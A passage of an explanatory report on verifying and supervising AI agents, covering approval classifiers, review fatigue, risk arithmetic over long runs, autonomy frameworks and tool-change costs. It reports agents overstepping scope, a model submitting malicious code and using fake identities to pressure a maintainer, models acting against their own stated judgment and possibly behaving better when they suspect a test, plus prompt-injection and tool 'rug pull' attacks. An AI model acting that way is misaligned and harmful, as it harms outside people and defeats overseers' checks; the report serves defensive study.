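with a minimum of 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches 80 percent of dangerous actions after 35 reviews and only 20 percent after 65. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 percent of all actions, 42 percent got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the result shows only that such an optimum can exist. The company would have to measure its own clerks to find theirs.

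### How automated classifiers choose what to examine

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's design as of March 2026. To save time and computation, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without a check. So do actions that the user's narrower standing rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change.
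3. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Neither a persuasive argument from the agent nor hidden text in a web page therefore reaches them directly.

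Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an overreaching action (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to send data out (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on a shared server. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would reduce the number wrongly blocked from 850 to 40, but the classifier would also miss more dangerous actions. The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the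 user had consented to.

Later results were better on clearly malicious actions. In the August study, the classifier caught 89 percent and missed 11 percent. After the safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic successful artificial attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4 percent. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent runs, and the limit rises to about 4 percent. There were also few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent, since attacks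 on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time without it. Automated review made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

An outside test in November 2026 gave much worse results, because it used ambiguous requests rather than obvious attacks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions outside the task's permitted scope and blocked 10 to 37 percent of those inside it. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved it.

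Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. The reviewers had no way to know these rules, and more powerful models did not consistently do better. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and they blocked only 2–3 percent of authorised actions.

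The added sentences were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answers. A company would have to write its own. If it can state a rule exactly, it can put the rule in the enforcement layer and use the classifier only for cases that need judgement.

### Blocking an action and completing the task safely

When the reviewer correctly blocks a payment, the invoice is still unpaid. The assistant then has to find an acceptable way to pay it, or a clerk has to take over, so a blocking rate doesn't show how much work an agent finishes safely.

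*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. One rule required the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing an order. In one setup, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the rules. If an action failed the check, the agent received the reason and could revise the action.

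The checker could stop up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, but safe completion stayed below 5 percent in most settings:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
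| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The blocking rate counts individual proposed actions, whereas safe completion requires a whole run to reach its goal with no violations. If an agent proposes ten non-compliant actions in a run and the checker independently catches each one 94 percent of the time, it catches all ten in only 54 percent of runs. In those runs, the agent must still finish the task without the blocked actions.

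Rates of safe completion were near zero with or without the checker, so the checker did not cause them. Its rejections also had little effect on whether agents finished. Runs with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for runs with neither. The models were poor at these tasks, and planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens without making them much better. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

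Both models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the finding. Stronger agents recover more often. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its reviewer's denials. In their example, the automated reviewer examines the 720 actions that leave the sandbox and denies seven. Codex continues safely after four of these and stops to ask the user about the other three.

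Telling the agent its limits at the start may work better than blocking its actions later. Yang and colleagues reran 128 tasks on each of the three coding agents and stated the permitted scope in the request. None of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 percent for Codex and from 21 to 49 percent for Qwen Code.

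*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that models sometimes failed to carry out actions that a person had approved, especially when the person approved some items in a batch and rejected others. A clerk who approves four of five payments should therefore check that the agent made all four.

### Actions, plans, exceptions and later checks

A company can arrange review in several ways, and the choice determines what makes the work grow:

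| What people review | Number of reviews grows with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action before it runs | Actions | Fatigue, and harm that depends on earlier steps |
| The plan before each task | Tasks | Details that the agent learns only while working |
| Exceptions | Unusual actions | Harmful actions that the sorting rules treat as ordinary |
| Records after the fact | The number of records sampled | Harm that nobody can undo |

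Reviewing each action can fail even when the reviewer is alert. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, and the approval prompt doesn't show what is in the file.

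They tested four versions of the approval prompt, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

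The summary more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the short description, but doubled the time per review. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from organising that information into a summary was uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the difference between the last two rows included zero. The summaries were correct by design, but a real system would sometimes get them wrong.

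People seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the gap does not show that they catch more danger in plans. But a user who disagrees with a plan has probably read it. One plan can also cover dozens of actions, so the number of reviews need not rise when a new tool makes each task longer.

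Plan review would add little for an assistant that always pays invoices the same way, because "read the invoice, look up the supplier, schedule the payment" is a good plan whether the invoice is real or fake. Plan review is more useful for unusual requests, such as a program to reconcile last year's accounts, provided the enforcement layer stops the agent from departing from the approved plan.

In review by exception, people review only some of the agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a classifier at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocks about 4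 percent of the actions it examines, and that about 7 percent of chats lead to at least one interruption.

People who see fewer approval prompts do not necessarily make better decisions about them. In Yan's experiment, one group could choose in advance to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four types of action. They mostly chose to be asked, and then approved 66.8 percent of the unwanted actions they saw. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3 percent of them. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups saw different selections of actions, but it suggests that a company should set firm rules for routine cases in advance.

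Checking records after the fact doesn't interrupt anyone and suits actions that people can reverse, such as edits to files under version control. But it requires complete records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action their agents take.

### Reviewing the accounts assistant's payments

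Review by exception is best for payments, with later checks on a sample of the rest. The assistant schedules payments instead of sending them immediately, so the company can require a delay of two working days. If the bank allows cancellations during that time, a clerk can still stop a payment.

The enforcement layer would still block any payment outside the fixed limits on amount and account. Ordinary code, not the assistant, would hold a payment for a clerk's approval if any of these is true:

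- It is the first payment to a supplier.
- The supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment.
- The amount does not match an order or differs greatly from earlier invoices.
- The day's payments to that supplier exceed a set total.

For each held payment, the clerk would see the invoice, the reason for the hold and the source of the bank details. If the details had changed, the clerk would phone the supplier on a number already in the records. All other payments would go ahead after the delay, and the clerk would check a random sample of them.

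Suppose the rules hold 30 of the 300 monthly payments. Reviewing those at five minutes each takes the clerk two and a half hours, and checking 30 of the other 270 at two minutes each takes another hour. The total is three and a half hours a month, compared with ten for reviewing every payment, and the clerk spends more time on the payments most likely to be false.

The sample gives little protection against a single bad payment, because the chance of that payment being sampled is only 11 percent. The sample is meant to show whether the rules are missing something. After a year, 360 checks without a false payment would support an upper limit of about 0.8 percent on the share of unheld payments that are false, if the clerk recognises every false one. The company can test whether the clerk does so by occasionally adding a fake invoice to the sample, much as Anthropic's vendor inserted dangerous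 commands.

A read-only calendar would not increase the number of held payments. Python would have to run in a sandbox with no access to the bank, so that every payment still went through these rules.

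## Matching assurance to the level of autonomy

Under review by exception, the accounts assistant keeps the same permissions but takes more actions between reviews. Each action is another chance for something to go wrong, so the company needs stronger evidence about each one to keep overall risk the same.

### Risk over a long run

Suppose each action breaks one of the company's limits with probability *p*, independently of the others. The agent gets through *L* actions without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ᴸ, so the chance of at least one failure is

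1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ

If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance is 0.5 percent over five actions, 4.9 percent over 50 and 39 percent over 500. To hold a 50-action run to a 1 percent risk, the company needs

*p* = 1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,000. The accounts assistant makes five tool calls for each payment, so 50 actions cover ten payments. The table keeps the risk between two checks at 1 percent and uses the rule of three for the last column:

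| When a clerk checks | Actions between checks | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean actions needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every payment | 5 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| After ten payments | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| After a month's 300 payments | 1,500 | 1 in 150,000 | 450,000 |

A tester can count whole runs instead. About 300 clean runs support a 1 percent limit however long they are, but a run of 1,500 actions takes roughly 300 times as much work as a run of five. Either way, the amount of testing grows in proportion to *L*.

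Cutting the work into shorter runs makes it safer only if somebody checks the results between runs. Without those checks, thirty runs with a 1 percent risk each have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure, the same as a single run of 1,500 actions with the same *p*.

Python makes *L* hard to count. One call to the Python tool can run a program that contacts a thousand addresses, so the company would have to count the program's actions rather than calls to the tool.

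### Clustered failures and changing hazards

Failures are often not independent, because one misleading email can cause errors in every action that follows it. If the average failure rate is still one in 1,000 actions but failures occur in groups of ten within a run, only about 0.5 percent of 50-action runs would contain a failure, compared with 4.9 percent if failures were independent. Each of those runs, however, would contain ten failures.

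The chance of at least one failure in a run of *L* actions is at most *L* × *p*, where *p* is the failure rate per action, even if failures cluster. A rate of one in 5,000 is therefore always strict enough to keep the risk for a 50-action run at or below 1%. However, that rate is hard to establish when the trials are not independent.

The failure rate may also change as a run goes on. The hazard is the chance that the next action fails, given that none has failed so far. A standard way to let it vary, the Weibull model, sets the chance of getting through *L* actions without a failure at

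exp(−(*L*/*λ*)^*κ*)

where *λ* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, falls if *κ* is less than 1 and rises if it is more. Take an agent with a 1 percent risk over 50 actions and let it run for 500:

| Hazard | *κ* | Risk over 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.7 | 4.9% |
| Constant | 1 | 9.6% |
| Rising | 1.3 | 18% |

The hazard might fall as a run goes on if most mistakes come from misreading the task at the start, or rise if the agent gets stuck and tries approaches it would not have tried earlier. A company that tests short runs and extrapolates could misjudge the risk of long ones by a factor of nearly four, so it should run at least some of its tests at full length.

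### What checkpoints change

A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until someone has reviewed its work. If the reviewer catches each failure with probability *d*, and the company can still undo it, the chance that a failure gets through is roughly

*L* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

If an agent takes 50 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failure, the risk of at least one failure is about 4.9 percent. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of failures reduces the risk of an uncaught failure to about 1 percent, the same as using an agent five times as reliable with no reviewer. A reviewer who caught only 13.6 percent, as the testers in Anthropic's August study did, would reduce it to about 4.2 percent.

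This formula does not include the number of checkpoints. Five reviews of ten actions each catch the same share of failures as one review of 50, unless the reviewer does better with short records or gets tired of frequent ones. Frequent checkpoints limit the damage done before anyone looks. If the assistant starts sending 500 dollars at a time to a false supplier, a review after every ten payments limits the loss to 5,000 dollars.

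The formula also leaves out actions that nobody can undo. A clerk can review a payment after the agent schedules it, because the payment waits two days, but has to review an email before the agent sends it.

Some checkpoints also restart the agent with an empty conversation. This doesn't change the risk if the hazard is constant. With the falling hazard above, ten fresh runs of 50 actions have a 9.6 percent risk, compared with 4.9 percent for one run of 500, because every restart repeats the risky early phase. With the rising hazard, restarting cuts the risk from 18 to 9.6 percent. A company can't tell whether restarting will raise or lower the risk unless it knows whether its agent's hazard rises or falls during a run.

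### How autonomy is changing

People are letting agents work for longer without stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and more ambitious projects contributed, as well as better models.

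New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work. That may be right, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and none of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous.

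On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Supervision was therefore less common on complex tasks, which tend to have more steps.

Anthropic also found that only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, though Claude classified them and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The accounts assistant, by contrast, emails a confirmation after each payment, so one in five of its actions is irreversible.

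These figures describe what users allow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports what models can do, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models since 2023.

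A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. If a company let its agent's runs lengthen at that pace, the acceptable failure rate per action would fall from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000 within a year, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can safely leave an agent alone for 27 hours. The hours measure how long a person would take, not how long the agent runs, and half the attempts fail. With a constant hazard, the same agent would reach a 1 percent failure rate on tasks of

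27 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.39 hours

or about 23 minutes of human work. If the hazard falls with *κ* at 0.7, the figure is under four minutes, because more of the failures come early. These are also failures to finish the task, many of them harmless. An agent could finish every task and still break the company's limits along the way.

### Frameworks that tie controls to autonomy

Several published frameworks link security controls to an agent's autonomy. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes, which it illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings:

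1. The agent suggests times but cannot book anything.
2. It prepares invitations and waits for a person to approve them.
3. It sends invitations by itself once a person has asked for a meeting.
4. It notices in some meeting notes that people agreed to meet, and sends invitations without being asked.

Higher scopes need stronger controls in six areas, including identity, memory and logging. For example, a read-only login is enough for agents at the lowest scope, while agents near the top need credentials that the system issues only when needed.

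The accounts assistant is in scope 2 if a clerk approves every email and payment, and in scope 3 if the clerk reviews only exceptions. It would move to scope 4 if incoming invoices triggered its runs. Adding the calendar or Python would not change its scope, so the matrix is little help in comparing those two tools.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant who gives feedback, an approver who signs off on important steps, or an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off. It proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may work, given a particular model, set of tools and environment.

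A new tool can invalidate the certificate, so adding the calendar or Python could require a renewal, though a minor change might be approved faster. An evaluator finds an agent's level by first running it with no help, then increasing the user's involvement until the agent reaches an accuracy threshold, *T*. The framework doesn't specify a value for *T*. More importantly, accuracy doesn't measure safety, so an agent that leaked a contract during every task could still qualify for the top level by finishing them all.

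*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of test runs. But *Levels of Autonomy* points out that code inspection misses how the agent and user interact.

The third framework is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in May 2026 by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the agencies' first guidance specifically on agents. The summary by CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, advises organisations to limit autonomy by refusing agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. It also advises them to model threats, monitor continuously and assess security regularly.

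Under the joint guidance, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature. This is sound advice for the accounts managers, but limiting an agent's access does not by itself limit its autonomy, since an agent with very little access can still work all month without review.

| Framework | What triggers more assurance | What it calls for | Quantities |
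|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Power to change things, no approval step, starting its own work | Stronger controls in six areas | None |
| *Levels of Autonomy* | Less user involvement, or a change in tools or environment | Outside evaluation and a new certificate | A threshold with no value |
| Five Eyes | Access to sensitive data or critical systems | Restricted access, monitoring and regular assessment | None in CISA's summary |

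A company that uses any of them still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The run-length formula can be used to set a target failure rate. If the clerk moves from checking every payment to checking after every ten, the failure rate per action has to be about ten times lower to keep the same chance of a failure between checks.

### Internet access in a July 2026 test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how much difference one permission can make. In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

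Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. AISI had allowed internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On a closed network, the testers would have had to guard mainly against an escape, but internet access meant they also had to protect everyone the agents could reach online. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

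Internet access also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so a tester could not apply the rule of three to them. The accounts assistant has a similar weakness, because a later run can read replies to emails that an earlier run sent.

Overlooking a permission that an agent has can lead to a great deal of checking later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly closed tests to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

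AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

### What models say and how they behave under test

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Agents on long tasks continue from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the situation.

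After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. When those edits were combined with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded.

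A reviewer therefore cannot replace test runs with questioning the agent, because asking the accounts assistant whether it would pay a suspicious invoice shows only how it answers that question.

As the task went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated, which the evidence did not support. This is one reason to suspect that this kind of failure becomes more likely as a long run goes on.

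Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
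| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't settle the question.

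GPT-5.5's rate of zero might rise with wider access, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, not harm or scope. GPT-6 Astra's high rate might be lower if it believed its tool results were real, since it stated in 89 percent of runs that they were fabricated.

All of these scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so the rates do not carry over to an assistant that pays invoices, but the problem of recognisable tests still applies. The accounts managers can reduce this problem by sending test invoices through the normal mailbox in the usual format, and by comparing the results with a sample of real payments.

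### Whether a better-behaved model needs less checking

Some developers and users argue that a model with a better record should be given more autonomy. The arithmetic supports them up to a point, since a tenfold drop in *p* allows ten times as many actions between reviews at the same risk. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. It also describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

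The opposing argument is that companies rarely keep everything else the same. The expected harm between reviews is roughly

*L* × *p* × *H*

where *H* is the average harm from a failure. If a new model fails a fifth as often, but the company lets it run ten times as long and gives it access that doubles the harm from each failure, the expected harm is 10 × 2 ÷ 5 = 4 times what it was before.

Greater ability can also raise *p*. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be because more capable models get past more practical obstacles. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

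The case for less checking is convincing when the job and the permissions stay the same and the company has measured the lower failure rate on its own tasks. The case is weak when the company also uses its better record to justify longer runs and new tools, because that record comes from shorter runs without those tools. A lower failure rate also doesn't justify removing limits from the enforcement layer, because those limits take little effort to keep and don't depend on an estimate of *p*.

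Even in the best case, extra testing offsets some of the work saved by checking less often. An agent allowed to run ten times as long between checks needs ten times as many actions without a failure to support the same limit. The accounts assistant takes 1,500 actions a month. If a clerk reviewed all of them and found no failures, collecting the 15,000 needed for a check after every ten payments would take ten months, and collecting enough for one check a month would take 25 years.

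Simulated runs could shorten this. But the company would probably want a newer model before the ten months were up, and the count would then start again. It would also start again if the company added the calendar or Python.

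## Estimating the work when one tool is added

Suppose the accounts managers want to estimate how much extra verification work a sixth tool, either the calendar or Python, would create. The assistant is already limited to emailing known suppliers and paying into accounts in the supplier records, and a clerk reviews payments by exception.

### What grows from five tools to six

| Groups of tools | With five | With six | New |
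|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Triples | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| All non-empty sets | 31 | 63 | 32 |

The company does not have to pay for the 63 sets. One closure check on all six tools covers every smaller set too.

The company still has to pay someone to think of the rules. A reviewer can check what each of the 5 new pairs and 10 new triples of tools makes possible. That leaves 16 new groups of four or more tools. Computing the closure can reveal dangers in those groups by chaining rules, as it did for the false payment, provided the reviewer has written every rule in the chain.

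If the new tool leaves the limits on the old tools intact, as the calendar does, the reviewer only has to read the 15 new groups. Python with network access can get around those limits, so the reviewer also has to reread the old pairs and triples, for a total of 35 groups.

Spera defines a measure of how much a new ability *v* opens up:

*gain = abilities in the closure with v − abilities in the closure without v*

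With the mail limit in place, the assistant's closure contains seven abilities. The calendar adds two: reading appointments and the forbidden outcome of a private appointment reaching a supplier. Python with network access adds five, including both outcomes the managers wanted to rule out from the start. Python in a sandbox with no network and no company credentials adds only the ability to run programs. The number of abilities a tool adds gives a quick hint about where the work will be, but it includes only what the rules mention.

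### Three estimates

The hours and prices below are assumptions to show the method, and a company should replace them with its own:

- Staff time costs 60 dollars an hour and a trial run costs 50 cents.
- The company wants to show that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails in real use, which takes 3,000 clean runs for any number of tools. The two stricter claims would take 18,000 or 108,000 runs with six tools.
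- A reviewer spends 12 minutes on each pair or triple.
- The assistant writes one program for each of its 300 monthly payments, and a clerk needs five minutes to review a program.

| Work in the first year | Calendar | Python with network | Python in a closed sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 2 hours | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| Policy writing | 4 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Combination analysis | 3 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours |
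| Trials: writing cases and reading results | 15 hours | 80 hours | 25 hours |
| Proof | 2 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Daily review | 0 hours | 300 hours | 30 hours |
| **Total staff time** | **26 hours** | **444 hours** | **72 hours** |
| Staff cost | $1,560 | $26,640 | $4,320 |
| 3,000 trial runs | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| **Total cost** | **$3,060** | **$28,140** | **$5,820** |

For the calendar, the policy hours go toward a filter that hides private appointments from the assistant. The trials include ten hours for writing cases, such as invitations with hidden instructions, and five hours for reading 150 of the runs. The proof row is small because a solver can recheck the mail and payment limits, so people only have to read the new conditions. Hand-written proofs would take more work, because a proof's size grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves.

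For Python with network access, the inventory covers everything on the machine, and the estimate adds an hour for each of the five old entries. The policy is mainly a list of addresses that programs may contact, and the proof shows that they can contact no others. Neither limits what a program sends to an approved address, so the clerk reads every program before it runs. This takes 25 hours a month, two thirds of the staff time. The trials also take a long time to judge. A search for code words misses encrypted text, so people read the runs, and the estimate allows five minutes for each of 600 runs.

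In the closed sandbox, a program can only return a result to the assistant. Anything the assistant does with the result must still pass the rules on mail and payments, so the clerk reads only one program in ten. The trials take more work than the calendar's did because a program could encode a contract before the assistant mails it to a supplier.

The sandbox removes 372 hours, or 89 percent, of the 418-hour difference between Python with network access and the calendar. Most of this saving comes from reading only one program in ten. If the clerk read every sandboxed program, the saving would fall to 24 percent of the difference. Sampling is reasonable because a bad program cannot send or pay anything itself, but a mistake in its calculations could still lead to a wrong payment within the limits. The managers also lose whatever they wanted network access for.

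The two assumptions that matter most are the price of a run and the time it takes to review a program in daily use:

| Assumption changed | Calendar | Python with network | Python in a closed sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,060 | $28,140 | $5,820 |
| A run costs 3 cents | $1,650 | $26,730 | $4,410 |
| A run costs 10 dollars | $31,560 | $56,640 | $34,320 |
| A program takes 2 minutes to review | $3,060 | $17,340 | $4,740 |
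| A program takes 10 minutes to review | $3,060 | $46,140 | $7,620 |

At 10 dollars a run, testing makes up most of each estimate, and Python with network access costs less than twice as much as the calendar instead of nine times as much. In every row, the three estimates keep the same order and confinement removes 88 or 89 percent of the difference. The estimates also leave out any restart of the 3,000 runs after a failure.

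### What to redo after a change

A company can keep much of this work when something changes later, but which parts it can keep depends on the change:

| What changes | What to redo | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds a tool | Its inventory entry, policies and rules, then the closure and the trials | Test cases, and proofs of old limits that the tool cannot get around |
| A tool's description | A reading of the new text, then the trials | Inventory, closure and proofs, if the tool itself is the same |
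| A tool's code | Its inventory entry and rules, then the closure and the trials | Limits on calls that the enforcement layer applies |
| The model | The trials | Inventory, policies, closure and proofs |
| A credential | The entry for every tool that uses it, the closure, and trials that touch newly reachable data | Test cases, and proofs about calls that don't depend on the credential |

A new model is the most frequent of these for many companies. Under the assumptions above, testing each new model would cost 1,800 dollars with the calendar (3,000 runs and five hours of reading) and 4,500 dollars with networked Python. The calendar adds little to this cost, because the assistant would need 3,000 new runs even with its original five tools.

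If a reviewer merely thinks of another rule, the program can update the old closure. The closure stays the same if the agent cannot reach all the rule's preconditions.

Removing a permission requires no new closure check, but the model may behave differently without the tool, so a claim about its failure rate still needs new trials.

### Tool definitions that change after approval

The model chooses tools partly by their descriptions, which an outside provider can edit at any time. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, calls it a "rug pull" when a provider passes a review with harmless descriptions and then swaps in malicious ones. At the time, according to the catalogue, the programs that connect models to these tools did not alert users when a definition changed. A provider can also make a series of edits that are each too small to raise an alarm.

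*MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of version pinning, which would tie an approval to one exact version of a description. It also describes research in which wording such as a priority label made models more likely to choose an attacker's tool over a trusted one. A new description therefore requires new trials, even if the tool works as before.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how often providers edit their entries in the protocol's official registry. The data cover 19,099 tool servers over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of servers had changed something in their entry and 3.3 percent had changed the description. If the accounts assistant used six typical servers that changed independently, the chance of at least one changed entry in a month would be

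1 − 0.881⁶ ≈ 53 percent

and the chance of a changed description would be about 18 percent. These are only a rough guide, because the registry's description is a blurb of up to 100 characters, separate from the descriptions that the model reads. A tool can also change while its entry stays the same.

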